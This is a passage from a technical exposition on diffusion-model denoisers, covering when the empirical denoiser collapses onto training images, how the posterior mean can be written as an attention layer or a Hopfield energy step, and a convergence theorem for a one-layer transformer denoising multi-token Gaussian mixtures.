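times the weight of x₁. This ratio falls below 1, and the weight concentrates on x₁, once

(d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²) > ln n.

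The average needs care because most of it comes from examples unusually close to y, and a finite training set may contain none. Biroli and colleagues handled this with the random energy model, which physicists developed to study glasses. They found that the average is accurate at noise levels above the threshold, so the formula correctly locates the collapse. Their version of the formula uses a diffusion time t, where σ² = e^(2t) − 1.

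CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, so ln n is 10.8. If we set s = 0.5 and treat the pixel values as independent, solving for σ gives a threshold of about 5.9.

| σ | (d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²) | Average weight of all other examples, relative to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At the threshold, the noise in each pixel is twelve times as large as the variation in the data, and a person would see only static. Each pixel value carries very little information about which image is underneath, but all 3,072 together are enough to identify one image out of 50,000. In the sampling schedule of Karras and colleagues, about 60% of the noise levels lie below the threshold of 5.9. If the pixels were independent, the empirical denoiser would therefore converge to a training image before most of the sampling steps.

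Hunt and colleagues give a more general threshold for collapse, which occurs when ln n equals the mutual information between a clean example and its noisy version. Mutual information measures how much the noisy version reveals about the clean one, and identifying one of n equally likely examples takes ln n units of information. For independent Gaussian coordinates, the mutual information is exactly (d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²). A small patch of an image reveals less than the whole, so a denoiser that sees only patches has a lower threshold.

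Their theorem also covers noisy versions of images outside the training set. For these, the empirical denoiser still gives almost all the weight to one training image below the threshold, which is the wrong answer. The theorem is exact only when ln n is very large, with corrections of order (ln ln n)/(ln n). For 50,000 images this ratio is about 0.22, so the change from averaging to copying may be fairly gradual.

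### Real images collapse at lower noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. A noisy photograph therefore carries less information about its source than the formula for independent pixels assumes. For Gaussian data with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along their principal directions, the mutual information is

½ Σ_i ln(1 + λ_i/σ²).

The logarithm grows more slowly as its argument increases, so for a given total variance this sum is largest when all the variances are equal. Correlations make them unequal, which lowers the threshold. If the variance in the CIFAR-10 example were spread equally over 100 directions, the threshold would be 5.6, and over ten directions it would be 3.2. Real images are not Gaussian either, and Hunt and colleagues use the fact that a Gaussian has the highest mutual information of any distribution with the same covariance. The figure of 6 for CIFAR-10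 is therefore an upper estimate.

Dodson and colleagues derived bounds from the distances between training examples, without assuming any distribution. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their theorem guarantees a weight above 0.95 on the source image when the noise level is below a threshold that averages 2.25, and a weight below 0.6 when it is above a threshold that averages 22.5. Both guarantees hold with 95% probability. The formula for independent pixels gives 7.4 for a training set of this size, which is between the two thresholds, but they are too far apart to test the formula closely.

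Biroli and colleagues give a condition for collapse that applies to any kind of data. Noise spreads each training example over a ball of radius about σ√d, and collapse begins when n such balls are too few to fill the region that noisy data from the true distribution would occupy. They measure both volumes using entropy, which they can estimate from a dataset.

They tested this criterion on networks trained on 2,000 ImageNet images, at two resolutions, and on 200 images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The training sets had to be small because, with more images, the network could not reproduce the sharp steps of the empirical denoiser at low noise. To locate the collapse, they paused a sampler that adds fresh noise, duplicated the half-finished image and let the two copies continue with independent noise. The copies usually ended at different training images if the pause came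 early, but at the same one if it came late. This change happened close to the noise level that the entropy criterion predicted, and also close to the average level at which a path's nearest training image last changed.

### How much data would prevent the copying

Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples needed to keep the threshold at a chosen noise level:

n = (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2).

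The number of examples needed to reach a given threshold grows exponentially with the dimension. With 3,072 independent pixel values, lowering the threshold to σ = 0.5 would take 2¹⁵³⁶ examples, or about 10⁴⁶², and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10²¹⁷³. When ln n is much smaller than d, the threshold is approximately s√(d/(2 ln n)), so a hundredfold increase in data, from 50,000 images to 5 million, lowers it only from 5.9 to 5.0.

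The threshold is above zero for any finite training set, but enough data could lower it to a noise level too small to see. The sampler could then stop just above the threshold and return a new image with a trace of noise.

Images may, however, vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) considers data that depend on only p underlying numbers, and finds that the required number of examples grows as e^p instead of e^d. This is far fewer examples when p is small, but p would have to be very small. Even with the ten directions in the earlier example, keeping the threshold down to σ = 0.1 would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples.

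Tests on image data also count against the objection. Hunt and colleagues cite experiments by several groups in which the empirical denoiser failed to generalise on datasets of realistic dimension. Dodson and colleagues built the empirical denoiser from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied it to noisy versions of images outside that set. Below σ = 0.3, almost every output was a near copy of a training image. A thousand images is a small set, so this result alone does not rule out that the empirical denoiser would generalise with more data. Biroli and colleagues attribute the success of practical models to a large dataset combined with a network that learns a smoother function than the empirical denoiser.

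## Writing the posterior mean as one attention layer

The empirical denoiser and an attention layer both return softmax-weighted averages. To write the denoiser as attention, let the noisy input y be the query and each clean example x_i be both a key and a value. The two then differ only in their softmax scores, which use squared distances in the denoiser and dot products in attention.

### From squared distances to dot products

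Expanding the squared distance gives

‖y − x_i‖² = ‖y‖² − 2 y·x_i + ‖x_i‖².

The term ‖y‖² is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. Dividing the rest by −2σ² leaves the score

(y·x_i − ‖x_i‖²/2)/σ².

If all the examples have the same norm, ‖x_i‖² cancels as well. The posterior weights are then exactly the attention weights for the scores y·x_i/σ².

The factor 1/σ² replaces the usual 1/√d and sets how sharply the softmax concentrates on single examples. Haddadi, Monfared and colleagues (2026) point out in *Denoising Diffusion Generative Models Secretly Calculate Attentions* that the usual scaling corresponds to a noise variance of √d, which is a noise level of about 2.8 for keys with 64 coordinates. A layer with a fixed scale can match the posterior mean at only one noise level, so a diffusion model would have to multiply the query by √d/σ² as σ falls. Over the range of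 noise levels that Karras and colleagues use, 1/σ² runs from 0.00016 to 250,000.

When the examples differ in length, plain dot products give the wrong answer. The training set {0, 1, 3} with y = 1.2 and σ = 1 shows by how much:

| Example | y·x_i | Weight from dot products | y·x_i − x_i²/2 | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.081 | 0.7 | 0.589 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.894 | −0.9 | 0.119 |
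| Output | | 2.76 | | 0.95 |

Leaving out the correction multiplies each example's weight by exp(x_i²/2σ²) before the softmax normalises the weights. The layer then behaves as if 3 were 90 times as common as 0 in the clean data. This distortion grows as the noise falls. At very low noise, the example with the largest dot product gets all the weight. For any positive y that example is 3, even when y is exactly 1.

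Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026), in *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, restore the missing term by adding one coordinate to the query and keys. They use (y, 1) as the query and (x_i, −‖x_i‖²/2) as the key, and keep x_i as the value. In the example, the query (1.2, 1) and the keys (0, 0), (1, −0.5) and (3, −4.5) have dot products of 0, 0.7 and −0.9, as required. They added the coordinate so that they could use fast attention software, which accepts only limited kinds of added terms in the scores.

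A standard attention layer cannot make this correction by itself, because it computes its keys by multiplying the tokens by a matrix, and ‖x_i‖² is not a linear function of x_i. Either an earlier part of the network would have to supply the squared length, or the tokens would need equal lengths. Many transformers rescale their tokens to a common length before each attention layer, up to a learned factor for each coordinate.

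Haddadi and colleagues instead drop the correction, on the grounds that the relevant examples have roughly equal lengths. Even small relative differences in length can matter, because the score divides the difference in squared length by 2σ². For 3,072 independent pixel values with standard deviation 0.5, the squared lengths average 768 and vary by about 20, which is less than 3%. At σ = 1, a difference of 20 changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

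### Denoising with clean examples in the prompt

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta tested whether ordinary training finds this construction. In their task, in-context denoising, each prompt is drawn from a new, randomly chosen distribution of clean vectors. The network receives L clean samples, called the context, and one further sample with Gaussian noise added. It is trained to predict the clean version of that last sample, with squared error as the loss. Because the distribution changes with every prompt, the network cannot store it in its weights and has to learn how to use the context.

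Their network is a single attention layer with two learned matrices, A and B:

output = A (w₁x₁ + … + w_L x_L), with w_t proportional to exp(x_t·By).

A mask excludes the noisy vector itself from the average. The construction above corresponds to A = αI and B = βI, where I is the identity matrix, α = 1 and β = 1/σ².

Their theorem covers any distribution whose clean vectors all have the same length, so that they lie on a sphere centred on the origin. The radius may differ from prompt to prompt. With α = 1 and β = 1/σ², the layer's output converges to the posterior mean under the true distribution as the context grows. The proof divides the top and bottom of the softmax average by L:

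output = [(1/L) Σ_t x_t exp(x_t·y/σ²)] / [(1/L) Σ_t exp(x_t·y/σ²)].

The numerator and denominator are now averages of independent random quantities, which are bounded because the vectors lie on a sphere. The law of large numbers therefore applies. Over the true distribution, the numerator converges to the average of x exp(x·y/σ²) and the denominator to the average of exp(x·y/σ²). The ratio of these limits is the posterior mean. For a finite context, the layer computes the context's empirical denoiser, which approaches the population denoiser as L increases. The theorem does not establish how large L must be for the two to be close.

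The three experiments used vectors with 16 coordinates, a context of 500 clean samples and 800 training prompts, and started from random weights.

| | Subspaces | Spheres | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Gaussian with variance 2 in each direction of a random 8-dimensional subspace | Uniform on a random 8-dimensional sphere of radius 1 | Eight clusters with variance 0.02 per coordinate and random centres at distance 1 from the origin |
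| Noise variance σ² | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted scales | αβ = 1/3 | α = 1, β = 10 | α = 1, β = 10 |
| Learned scales | αβ = 0.327 | Near the predicted loss valley | α ≈ 1, β = 5.127 |

In all three cases, training drove both matrices close to multiples of the identity, and the error came close to the lowest possible value.

For the subspaces, the best denoiser projects y onto the subspace and multiplies the result by 2/3. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, is enough for this:

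output = (αβ/L) Σ_t x_t (x_t·y).

With variance 2 in each direction, the sum divided by L is close to twice the projection of y, so setting αβ = 1/3 gives the required factor of 2/3. The trained linear layer reached αβ = 0.327, and its error approached the theoretical minimum as the context grew. When Smart and colleagues changed the dimension of the subspace without retraining, the layer still worked, with only a mild loss of accuracy, if the context was long enough.

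A softmax layer did about as well on the subspaces, with β = 0.194 and α = 1.607. It had learned to approximate linear attention. When the scores are small, exp(u) is close to 1 + u, so the weights are almost linear in the scores, and a larger α makes up for the smaller β.

Gaussian vectors differ in length, so the theorem does not apply here. However, omitting the norm correction changes only the scale of the output, which α can correct. For Gaussian data with this variance and an unlimited context, the softmax average equals exactly 2β times the projection of y, for any β. With α = 1 and β = 1, the layer would return twice the projection instead of two thirds of it.

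On the spheres, the learned scales differed somewhat from α = 1 and β = 10, although the error was nearly optimal. Smart and colleagues computed the loss over a grid of α and β and found a long valley of low loss along which αβ stays roughly constant. The learned and predicted scales both lie in this valley. The mirror-image scales, α = −1 and β = −10, are also a solution because a sphere contains the opposite of each of its points.

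### Why a key-query scale of 5 works nearly as well as 10

The mismatch looks larger for the clusters, where training reached a β of 5.127 against a predicted 10. However, the prediction of 10 assumes that every sample sits exactly at the centre of its cluster. In the experiment, the clusters have a variance of 0.02 per coordinate. The posterior mean is then

(1/6) y + (5/6) × (a softmax average of the cluster centres).

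The fraction 1/6 is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1). It appears because the position of y carries some information about where the clean vector lies in the cluster.

With a long context, plain attention produces a similar formula. Within each cluster, samples that point towards y get more weight, which shifts the average in that direction. For α = 1, the output is

0.02β y + (a softmax average of the cluster centres, with scores βμ·y),

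where μ is a cluster centre. In this formula, β controls the sharpness of the softmax and also how much of the noisy input passes through. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to representing the posterior mean for clusters with a single attention head, since the same matrices govern both terms.

Training therefore has to find a compromise value of β. At β = 10, a fifth of y passes through, and most of y's squared length comes from noise. A smaller β lets in less noise but makes the choice of cluster less sharp. The choice is still sharp enough at β = 5.127. If y lies near one centre and the other seven centres are at right angles to it, the right cluster gets 96% of the weight, compared with 99.97% at β = 10.

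A rough calculation shows how little is at stake. Ignore the weight on the wrong clusters, and write c = 0.02β for the share of y that passes through. With 16 coordinates, the expected squared error for an unlimited context is

2.6c² + 0.32(1 − c)².

The first term comes from the noise and the cluster centre that pass through with y, and the second from the part of the sample's offset within its cluster that the layer does not recover. The minimum is at β ≈ 5.5, close to the learned value. The error is 0.285 at β = 5.127 and 0.309 at β = 10, compared with 0.267 for the exact posterior mean. In Smart and colleagues' grid, the learned and predicted scales again lie in the same broad valley.

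### Attention as a step downhill

In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues connected attention with an older model of memory, the network John Hopfield introduced in 1982. A Hopfield network stores patterns as the low points of an energy function. When it starts from a damaged version of a pattern, it changes its state to lower the energy until it settles at a low point, ideally the original pattern. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) traces how the capacity of these networks grew. Hopfield's version could store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Later researchers made the capacity grow exponentially with the number of neurons by using energy functions that respond more steeply to the overlap between the state and each pattern.

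Ramsauer and colleagues used the energy

E(s) = ‖s‖²/2 − (1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·s),

where s is the state and the x_i are the stored patterns. The first term keeps the state from growing without limit, and the second lowers the energy near the patterns. The gradient is

∇E(s) = s − Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(β x_i·s).

A downhill step of size 1 goes from s to s − ∇E(s). The two copies of s cancel, leaving the softmax average of the patterns. This average is exactly the output of an attention layer whose query is s and whose keys and values are the patterns.

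Diffusion models lead to the same energy, as Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, showed. Take the noisy density p(y) for a finite training set and define the energy as −σ² log p(y). Apart from a constant, it equals

‖y‖²/2 − σ² log Σ_i exp((y·x_i − ‖x_i‖²/2)/σ²).

If the examples all have the same norm, this is the energy of Ramsauer and colleagues with β = 1/σ². Its gradient is −σ² times the score, so a gradient descent step of size 1 moves y to y + σ²∇log p(y), which is the posterior mean by Tweedie's formula.

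The noise level determines how many minima the energy has. Pham describes three kinds of minimum in Ramsauer and colleagues' energy. When β is small, the only minimum is near the average of all the patterns. At intermediate values, minima can form at the averages of groups of similar patterns, and when β is large, each pattern has its own minimum. For data that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the energy's gradient is y − tanh(y/σ²). When σ is at least 1, the only minimum is at zero. When σ is below 1, there are two minima, which move towards +1 and −1 as the noise falls.

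Ambrogioni argues that the patterns need not have equal lengths when the noise is very low, because the length of the pattern that dominates the softmax only shifts the energy by a constant. This is true once one pattern dominates, but the lengths also affect which pattern does. For the patterns {0, 1, 3}, the energy without the norm correction has no local minimum at 1 for any positive β, because the softmax average at s = 1 is always above 1.33, so the next step moves away from 1. With the correction, 1 is a local minimum when the noise is small.

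Another difference is that a Hopfield network keeps β fixed and moves only downhill in energy, while a diffusion sampler increases β as the noise falls. Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step. In *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit*, Hess and Morris (2025) treat diffusion models as associative memories with added noise, which change from generating to recalling as the noise vanishes.

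Smart and colleagues extended the energy to their trained layers by replacing ‖s‖²/2 with ‖s‖²/(2α) and taking a step of size α. The energy's minima depend on the context samples, so every prompt has its own energy. An attention layer's output can be a gradient step only if its Jacobian is symmetric, which constrains the matrices A and B. Multiples of the identity satisfy this constraint.

### Why repeating the step can worsen the estimate

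A Hopfield network repeats its update until it reaches a low point of its energy. For denoising, one step is best, because the first step from y gives the posterior mean, and moving away from that mean raises the expected squared error by the square of the distance moved.

The two-point data show two ways in which repetition goes wrong:

| Start | After one step | After two | After many | Expected error after one step | After many |
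|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.5, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| y = 0.1, σ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.24 |

At σ = 1, every starting point ends at zero, so the final estimate contains no information about the input. At σ = 0.5, the state ends almost exactly at +1, although the input was only slight evidence for +1. Repeating the step treats the first estimate as a new noisy observation, and so counts the same evidence again.

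Smart and colleagues observed the first kind of failure with 20 stored points on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10. Repeated steps took the state to the same distant valley, whatever the query. For the subspace data, each further step multiplies the estimate by 2/3, so the expected error rises from 5.3 after one step to 6.5 after two, and approaches 16 as the estimate shrinks to zero.

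A diffusion sampler also runs its denoiser many times, but it aims for a plausible sample instead of the most accurate estimate.

### Generating images without training a denoiser

If an attention layer with stored examples is the exact minimiser of the training loss, it can replace the trained network. It would return copies of training images if used on whole images. In 2026, two groups reported ways to avoid this copying.

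Qiu and colleagues generate variations on a single reference image. With one training image, the whole-image empirical denoiser always returns that image, because all the weight has nowhere else to go. They therefore apply it to patches. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the reference image into all its overlapping patches of 15 by 15 pixels, and store them as keys and values.
2. Start from an image of pure noise and cut it into patches in the same way.
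3. Denoise each noisy patch by attention over the stored patches, with the norm correction and the current value of σ.
4. Reassemble the image, using mainly the centre of each denoised patch.
5. Lower the noise level and repeat, for ten steps in all.

By the end of sampling, each patch is nearly a copy of a stored patch, but different parts of the image can match different stored patches, so the whole image can be new. Patches of this size preserve texture but not layout. To get the layout right, the method first generates a small version of the image, in which a patch covers about half the width, and then adds detail at successively larger sizes.

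Qiu and colleagues compared the results with three diffusion models that other groups had designed for training on a single image. Over 15 reference images, the patch method matched the local statistics of the reference about as well as the best of the three. Its mean distance was 0.29 compared with 0.31, a difference that means little because the scores varied so much between images. The patch method's outputs were more varied, with a diversity score of 0.49 compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the trained models. The trained models took 1.5 to 8 hours to train on each image, while the patch method needed no training and took about three seconds to generate an image on the same type of graphics card.

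An older method that replaces each patch with its single nearest neighbour scored much better on local statistics, with a distance of 0.06. Many of its outputs were nearly identical to the reference image, which the score does not penalise.

The computation required by the patch method grows with the square of the number of pixels, because every noisy patch attends to every stored one. For a 1,024 by 1,024 image, a plain implementation took 734 seconds and optimised attention software took 402. Working on a compressed version of the image reduced this to 0.65 seconds, but the compression relies on a trained network. For very large images, Qiu and colleagues also restrict each average to about five near neighbours, which loses little quality because few patches carry much weight at low noise. With all three measures, they generated a billion-pixel image in 14 minutes.

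Haddadi and colleagues use a collection of images instead of one. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and store the compressed training images. To generate an image, they choose a compressed query, find its nearest stored neighbours, and compute a separate attention average at each spatial position. The autoencoder then turns the result into an image. Generation takes 0.02 seconds per image on the FFHQ face dataset, compared with 0.17 seconds for the diffusion model they trained as a baseline.

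They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Trained diffusion model | Attention over stored images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.30 | 8.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 13.00 | 14.60 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 8.60 | 16.58 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 30.49 | 32.15 |

The attention method did better on digits, slightly worse on clothing and celebrity faces, and much worse on FFHQ. This measure does not detect copying either. With three neighbours, the FFHQ score improved from 27.43 to 16.58 as Haddadi and colleagues lowered σ from 30 to 0.001. At σ = 0.001, nearly all the weight at each position goes to the closest stored vector, so the score may have improved partly because the outputs resembled stored images more closely.

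### Clean examples at the time of use

All these layers receive clean examples while denoising. The prompts of Smart and colleagues contain 500 clean samples from the right distribution, and the method of Qiu and colleagues keeps the patches of the reference image in memory throughout sampling. A deployed image model has only its weights and the noisy input. Its self-attention layers take their keys and values from that input, so the tokens they average are also noisy. Any information the model retains about its training images must therefore be stored in its weights.

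The formula describes the function that perfect training would produce, and it would be the same for a network with no attention layers. Haddadi and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models themselves use attention therefore does not follow from it.

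## Training attention to average noisy tokens of the same pattern

An image often contains many similar patches, each with its own independent noise, so self-attention can remove noise by averaging their tokens. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (Li, Min and Vidal, 2026) proves that gradient descent leads a small transformer to this strategy, which the paper calls mean denoising.

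### Inputs built from repeated patterns

Li and colleagues call their data distribution the multi-token Gaussian mixture. Each clean input consists of P tokens with d coordinates each. The distribution has M fixed vectors μ₁, …, μ_M, called patterns, which are all at right angles to one another. An input arises in three steps:

1. Choose K of the M patterns, with every subset equally likely.
2. Rescale the proportions of the chosen patterns so that they add up to 1.
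3. For each token, pick one of the chosen patterns according to these proportions, and add independent Gaussian variation with standard deviation ρ to every coordinate.

They illustrate this with a photograph of an eagle, in which each token belongs to the sky, the bird or a cloud. The tokens have no positions, so the model does not account for where the sky is in the picture.

Adding noise at level σ turns each clean token x_p into y_p = x_p + σz_p, so each noisy token has variance ρ² + σ² around its pattern in every coordinate.

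Noisy tokens of different patterns are easier to tell apart when the patterns are longer. The proof assumes each pattern has squared length d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. With d = 64, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the dot product of two noisy tokens averages 64 if they share a pattern and 0 if they do not, with a standard deviation of about 15 in both cases. If the patterns had length 1 instead, the averages would be 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of about 9, so a single dot product would be almost useless for telling whether two tokens share a pattern.

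### A network with one attention matrix

The network has one attention layer with one head. It estimates the noise in each token by subtracting an attention average from the token and rescaling the difference:

ẑ_p = c(σ) (y_p − a_p), with a_p = Σ_i w_pi y_i and w_pi proportional to exp(y_i·Wy_p/((1 + σ²)d)).

The learned parts are the matrix W, shared across noise levels, and one number c(σ) for each noise level. Li and colleagues use the scaling of Ho and colleagues, so converting their formula introduces the factor 1 + σ², since ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²). Li and colleagues' output scale, v_t, equals c(σ)/√ᾱ.

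The queries, keys and values all come from a single noisy input, not from stored training images or clean samples like those in the prompts of Smart and colleagues. Each token also attends to itself.

### An estimator that knows the patterns

Suppose that a helper tells the denoiser which pattern each token came from. The clean token is then Gaussian around a known pattern μ, with variance ρ², so the shrinkage rule for Gaussian data applies. The best estimate attributes a share σ²/(σ² + ρ²) of the difference y_p − μ to the added noise, and dividing by σ gives the estimate of z_p:

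E[z_p | y, patterns] = σ/(σ² + ρ²) × (y_p − μ).

Li and colleagues call this the oracle estimator. Its expected squared error is ρ²/(ρ² + σ²) per coordinate. The network's formula has the same form, with a_p in place of μ, so it matches the oracle if a_p equals the pattern and c(σ) equals σ/(σ² + ρ²).

The actual posterior mean cannot depend on the unknown μ, so it uses the average pattern given all the noisy tokens instead. Computing that average requires weighing every possible choice of K patterns. With M = 8 and K = 4 there are only 70 choices, which a computer can handle, but the general formula is too unwieldy for a proof about training. Li and colleagues therefore compare the network with the oracle. Extra information cannot raise the lowest possible squared error, so the oracle's error is a lower bound for any denoiser. They also prove that the posterior mean comes close to this bound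 when each input has many tokens.

For this data model, however, the posterior mean barely depends on the other tokens. The M patterns are fixed features of the distribution, so the population denoiser already contains them and only has to identify which one a token came from. With d = 64, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the boundary between two patterns lies 5.4 standard deviations from either of them, so a single token is nearly always enough to identify its pattern. The posterior mean can then use the exact pattern.

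The network of Li and colleagues cannot do this, because its output is always a combination of the input tokens. W can record the directions of the patterns and use them to compare tokens, but the network still has to estimate each pattern from the noisy tokens it receives. An earlier paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), derives an attention-like layer from the problem of denoising one token whose clean version lies near one of several flat subspaces. The layer's matrices contain the subspaces, and with only one token there is nothing to average over. Li and colleagues start from an untrained W and follow gradient descent rather than deriving the layer.

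### How training groups the tokens

For a given output scale, the network's error depends on the distance between the attention average a_p and the true pattern μ. Before training, attention is spread over all the tokens, so a_p is a mixture of all their patterns. Moving attention from a token with a different pattern to one with the same pattern brings a_p closer to μ and lowers the loss. Each gradient step on W therefore raises the score y_i·Wy_p for pairs that share a pattern. Li and colleagues prove that the scores of other pairs stay smaller by a factor of order (log d)/√d.

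Training changes W mainly along the pattern directions, because the noise points in random directions and cancels in the average gradient. With a plain dot product, a token's product with itself would include the squared length of its own noise. In the example with d = 64, this product is about 134, compared with 64 for another token of the same pattern. Each token could therefore attend mostly to itself, which would make y_p − a_p close to zero, so the network would estimate almost no noise. If W compares tokens only along eight pattern directions, a token's score with itself is only about 14% higher than with other tokens of its pattern.

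Once the scores between tokens that share a pattern are large enough, the softmax puts most of its weight on those tokens. Li and colleagues prove that, after training, the tokens that share the query's pattern receive at least 1 − √ε of the total weight, where ε is the target accuracy, and that the weights on the other tokens with that pattern are almost equal. Equal weights reduce noise because the noise variance of a weighted average is (ρ² + σ²) times the sum of the squared weights. For m tokens, that sum is lowest, at 1/m, when every weight is 1/m.

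The weights become equal only in high dimensions. When d = 64 and σ = 1, noise makes the overlap between a key and its pattern vary by about 13% from key to key. For a score of 4, the weights then typically differ by a factor of about 1.7. With d = 6,400, the overlap would vary by 1.3% and the weights would differ by a factor of about 1.05.

The scores only have to be large enough to separate the patterns and small enough that slight differences between keys don't make the average uneven. They don't have to match 1/σ² at each noise level, because the attention weights are not posterior weights of training examples.

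The output scale c(σ) turns the average into a noise estimate. With attention fixed, the loss at each noise level is a quadratic function of c(σ), and each gradient descent step shrinks the distance between c(σ) and the minimum by a constant factor. The minimum is close to the oracle's value, σ/(σ² + ρ²). At σ = 0.14, the noise estimate should account for only 18% of the difference y_p − a_p, because most of the difference is natural variation between clean tokens. At σ = 2.2, it should account for 98%.

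### A case with 256 tokens

Take an input with P = 256 tokens, four equally common patterns, ρ = 0.3 and ᾱ = 0.5, which corresponds to σ = 1. Each pattern has about 64 tokens. If attention is perfectly even over them, the variance around the pattern falls by a factor of 64:

| | Written as x + σz | In the scaling of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one noisy token around its pattern | 1.09 | 0.545 |
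| Variance of the average of 64 tokens | 0.017 | 0.0085 |
| Output scale | 0.92 | 1.30 |

The output scale in the last column is √0.5/0.545. The two columns describe the same computation, because the shrunken input is the original input divided by √2.

The benefit of attention shows in the error of the noise estimate. The table gives the expected squared error per coordinate at σ = 1, with the best output scale in each case:

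| What the network subtracts from each token | Error |
|---|---|
| The token itself | 1.00 |
| The average of all 256 tokens | 0.46 |
| The average of the 64 tokens with the same pattern | 0.097 |
| The exact pattern (oracle) | 0.083 |

Grouping the tokens correctly removes most of the avoidable error. The remaining gap of 0.014, about 17% of the oracle's error, comes from the noise left in the average and is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per pattern.

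Attention can reach this point with moderate scores. If pairs with different patterns score zero, a score of 4 for pairs with the same pattern puts 95% of the weight on tokens with the same pattern, and a score of 5.7 puts 99% on them. But the network uses the same W at every noise level, and its scores fall as the noise grows. A W that gives a score of 5.7 at σ = 1 gives 1.9 at σ = 2.2, which puts only 69% of the weight on the right tokens. A larger W would sharpen attention at high noise but make it less even at low noise.

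### The convergence theorem

The theorem concerns gradient descent on the expected noise-prediction loss. The loss is not convex in W, so it was not obvious in advance that gradient descent would reach a good solution. Let ν be the probability that a random token comes from the rarest pattern, averaged over the choice of K patterns, and let η be the step size. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average of 1/σ² over the noise levels. For a target accuracy ε, the theorem requires the following, up to constants that it does not specify:

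| Quantity | Must be at least of order |
|---|---|
| Coordinates per token, d | (1/ε) log(1/ν) |
| Tokens per input, P | (ρ² + 1)(log d)/(νε) |
| Noise levels, T | log d |
| Training iterations | (1/ε + 1/ν³)/(η ν SNR³) |

The step size must not exceed a constant, and ε must be smaller than some power of the smallest pattern proportion. With high probability, the trained network's loss is then within order ε of the lowest loss any denoiser could reach. Li and colleagues derive this by first bounding the gap between the network's loss and the oracle's.

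Because the estimated score is −ẑ/σ, a bound on the noise error also bounds the score error. Averaging over the noise levels multiplies ε by a factor of order SNR. In Li and colleagues' scaling, the factor is SNR + 1.

The number of tokens has to grow in proportion to 1/ε because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of tokens averaged. With eight equally common patterns, d = 64, ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the condition on P requires about 3,600 tokens if the unspecified constant is 1. The network trained well with 256 tokens in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

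The condition on P is also partly due to the network's design. When d is large, the posterior mean can identify a pattern from a single token, so a network that could store and output the patterns would not need so many tokens.

The number of iterations includes a 1/ε term because training slows in its late stages, as attention improves. The gradient on W is proportional to the square of the weight that attention still gives to the wrong tokens. The scores grow only with the logarithm of the number of iterations, and halving the misplaced weight takes about four times as many iterations. The number of iterations also depends on SNR because patterns are harder to see in noisy inputs, so these inputs contribute less to the gradient.

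### Rare patterns and changed proportions

Two effects delay the learning of a rare pattern. Its tokens make up a small part of the loss, so they contribute little to each gradient step. They also receive little attention at the start, because uniform attention gives each pattern a weight equal to its share of the tokens. For one pattern's tokens to receive half the weight, their score must exceed the other tokens' score by the logarithm of the ratio of the number of other tokens to the number of their own. This is ln 3, or about 1.1, for a pattern that makes up a quarter of the tokens, and ln 99, or about 4.6, for one that makes up 1%.

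The theorem's iteration count is high enough for the model to learn even the pattern that takes longest. When 1/ν³ is much larger than 1/ε, the count grows as 1/ν⁴, so halving the frequency of the rarest pattern can require 16 times as many iterations.

The number of patterns an input can contain, K, affects the iteration count when the patterns' original proportions are unequal. The best case is K = 1, where ν = 1/M because the uniform choice of subset makes all M patterns equally common overall. The worst case is K = M, where ν is the smallest original proportion, which may be far lower. When the original proportions are equal, ν = 1/M for every K.

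Changing the mix of patterns after training does little harm. The score for two tokens depends on W and the tokens, not on how common their pattern is, and training has already made the scores large enough for every pattern. A new input only needs enough tokens of each pattern to average. For example, a pattern that makes up 5% of 256 tokens has about 13, so at σ = 1 the variance of the average is 0.084 instead of 0.017. The network still averages the right tokens, but its estimate of the pattern is less precise. Li and colleagues prove that the error stays within order ε for any new proportions if P is large enough for the rarest pattern in the new mix.

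This guarantee covers new proportions of the same patterns but not a completely new pattern, because nothing in training raises W along the new pattern's direction.

### The synthetic experiment

Li and colleagues trained the one-layer network on data from their own model, with d = 64, M = 8, P = 256, ρ = 0.3 and usually K = 4. Their 50 noise levels, converted to the x + σz form, run from σ = 0.14 to about 2.2. The 25th level is almost exactly σ = 1, so the worked case above corresponds to the middle of the schedule. They tested the network on pattern proportions drawn independently of the training proportions.

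The oracle's loss was close to the lowest possible loss, as the theory predicts. During training, the network's loss fell to nearly the same value, the error in the score fell to nearly zero, and the attention weight on tokens with the query's pattern rose to nearly 1.

This last measurement does not establish mean denoising on its own. A token shares its own pattern, so a layer in which each token attended only to itself would also score 1. The low loss rules out such a layer, because it could not predict any noise. Neither result directly measures how evenly the weight is spread over the other tokens, which is the second property in the theory.

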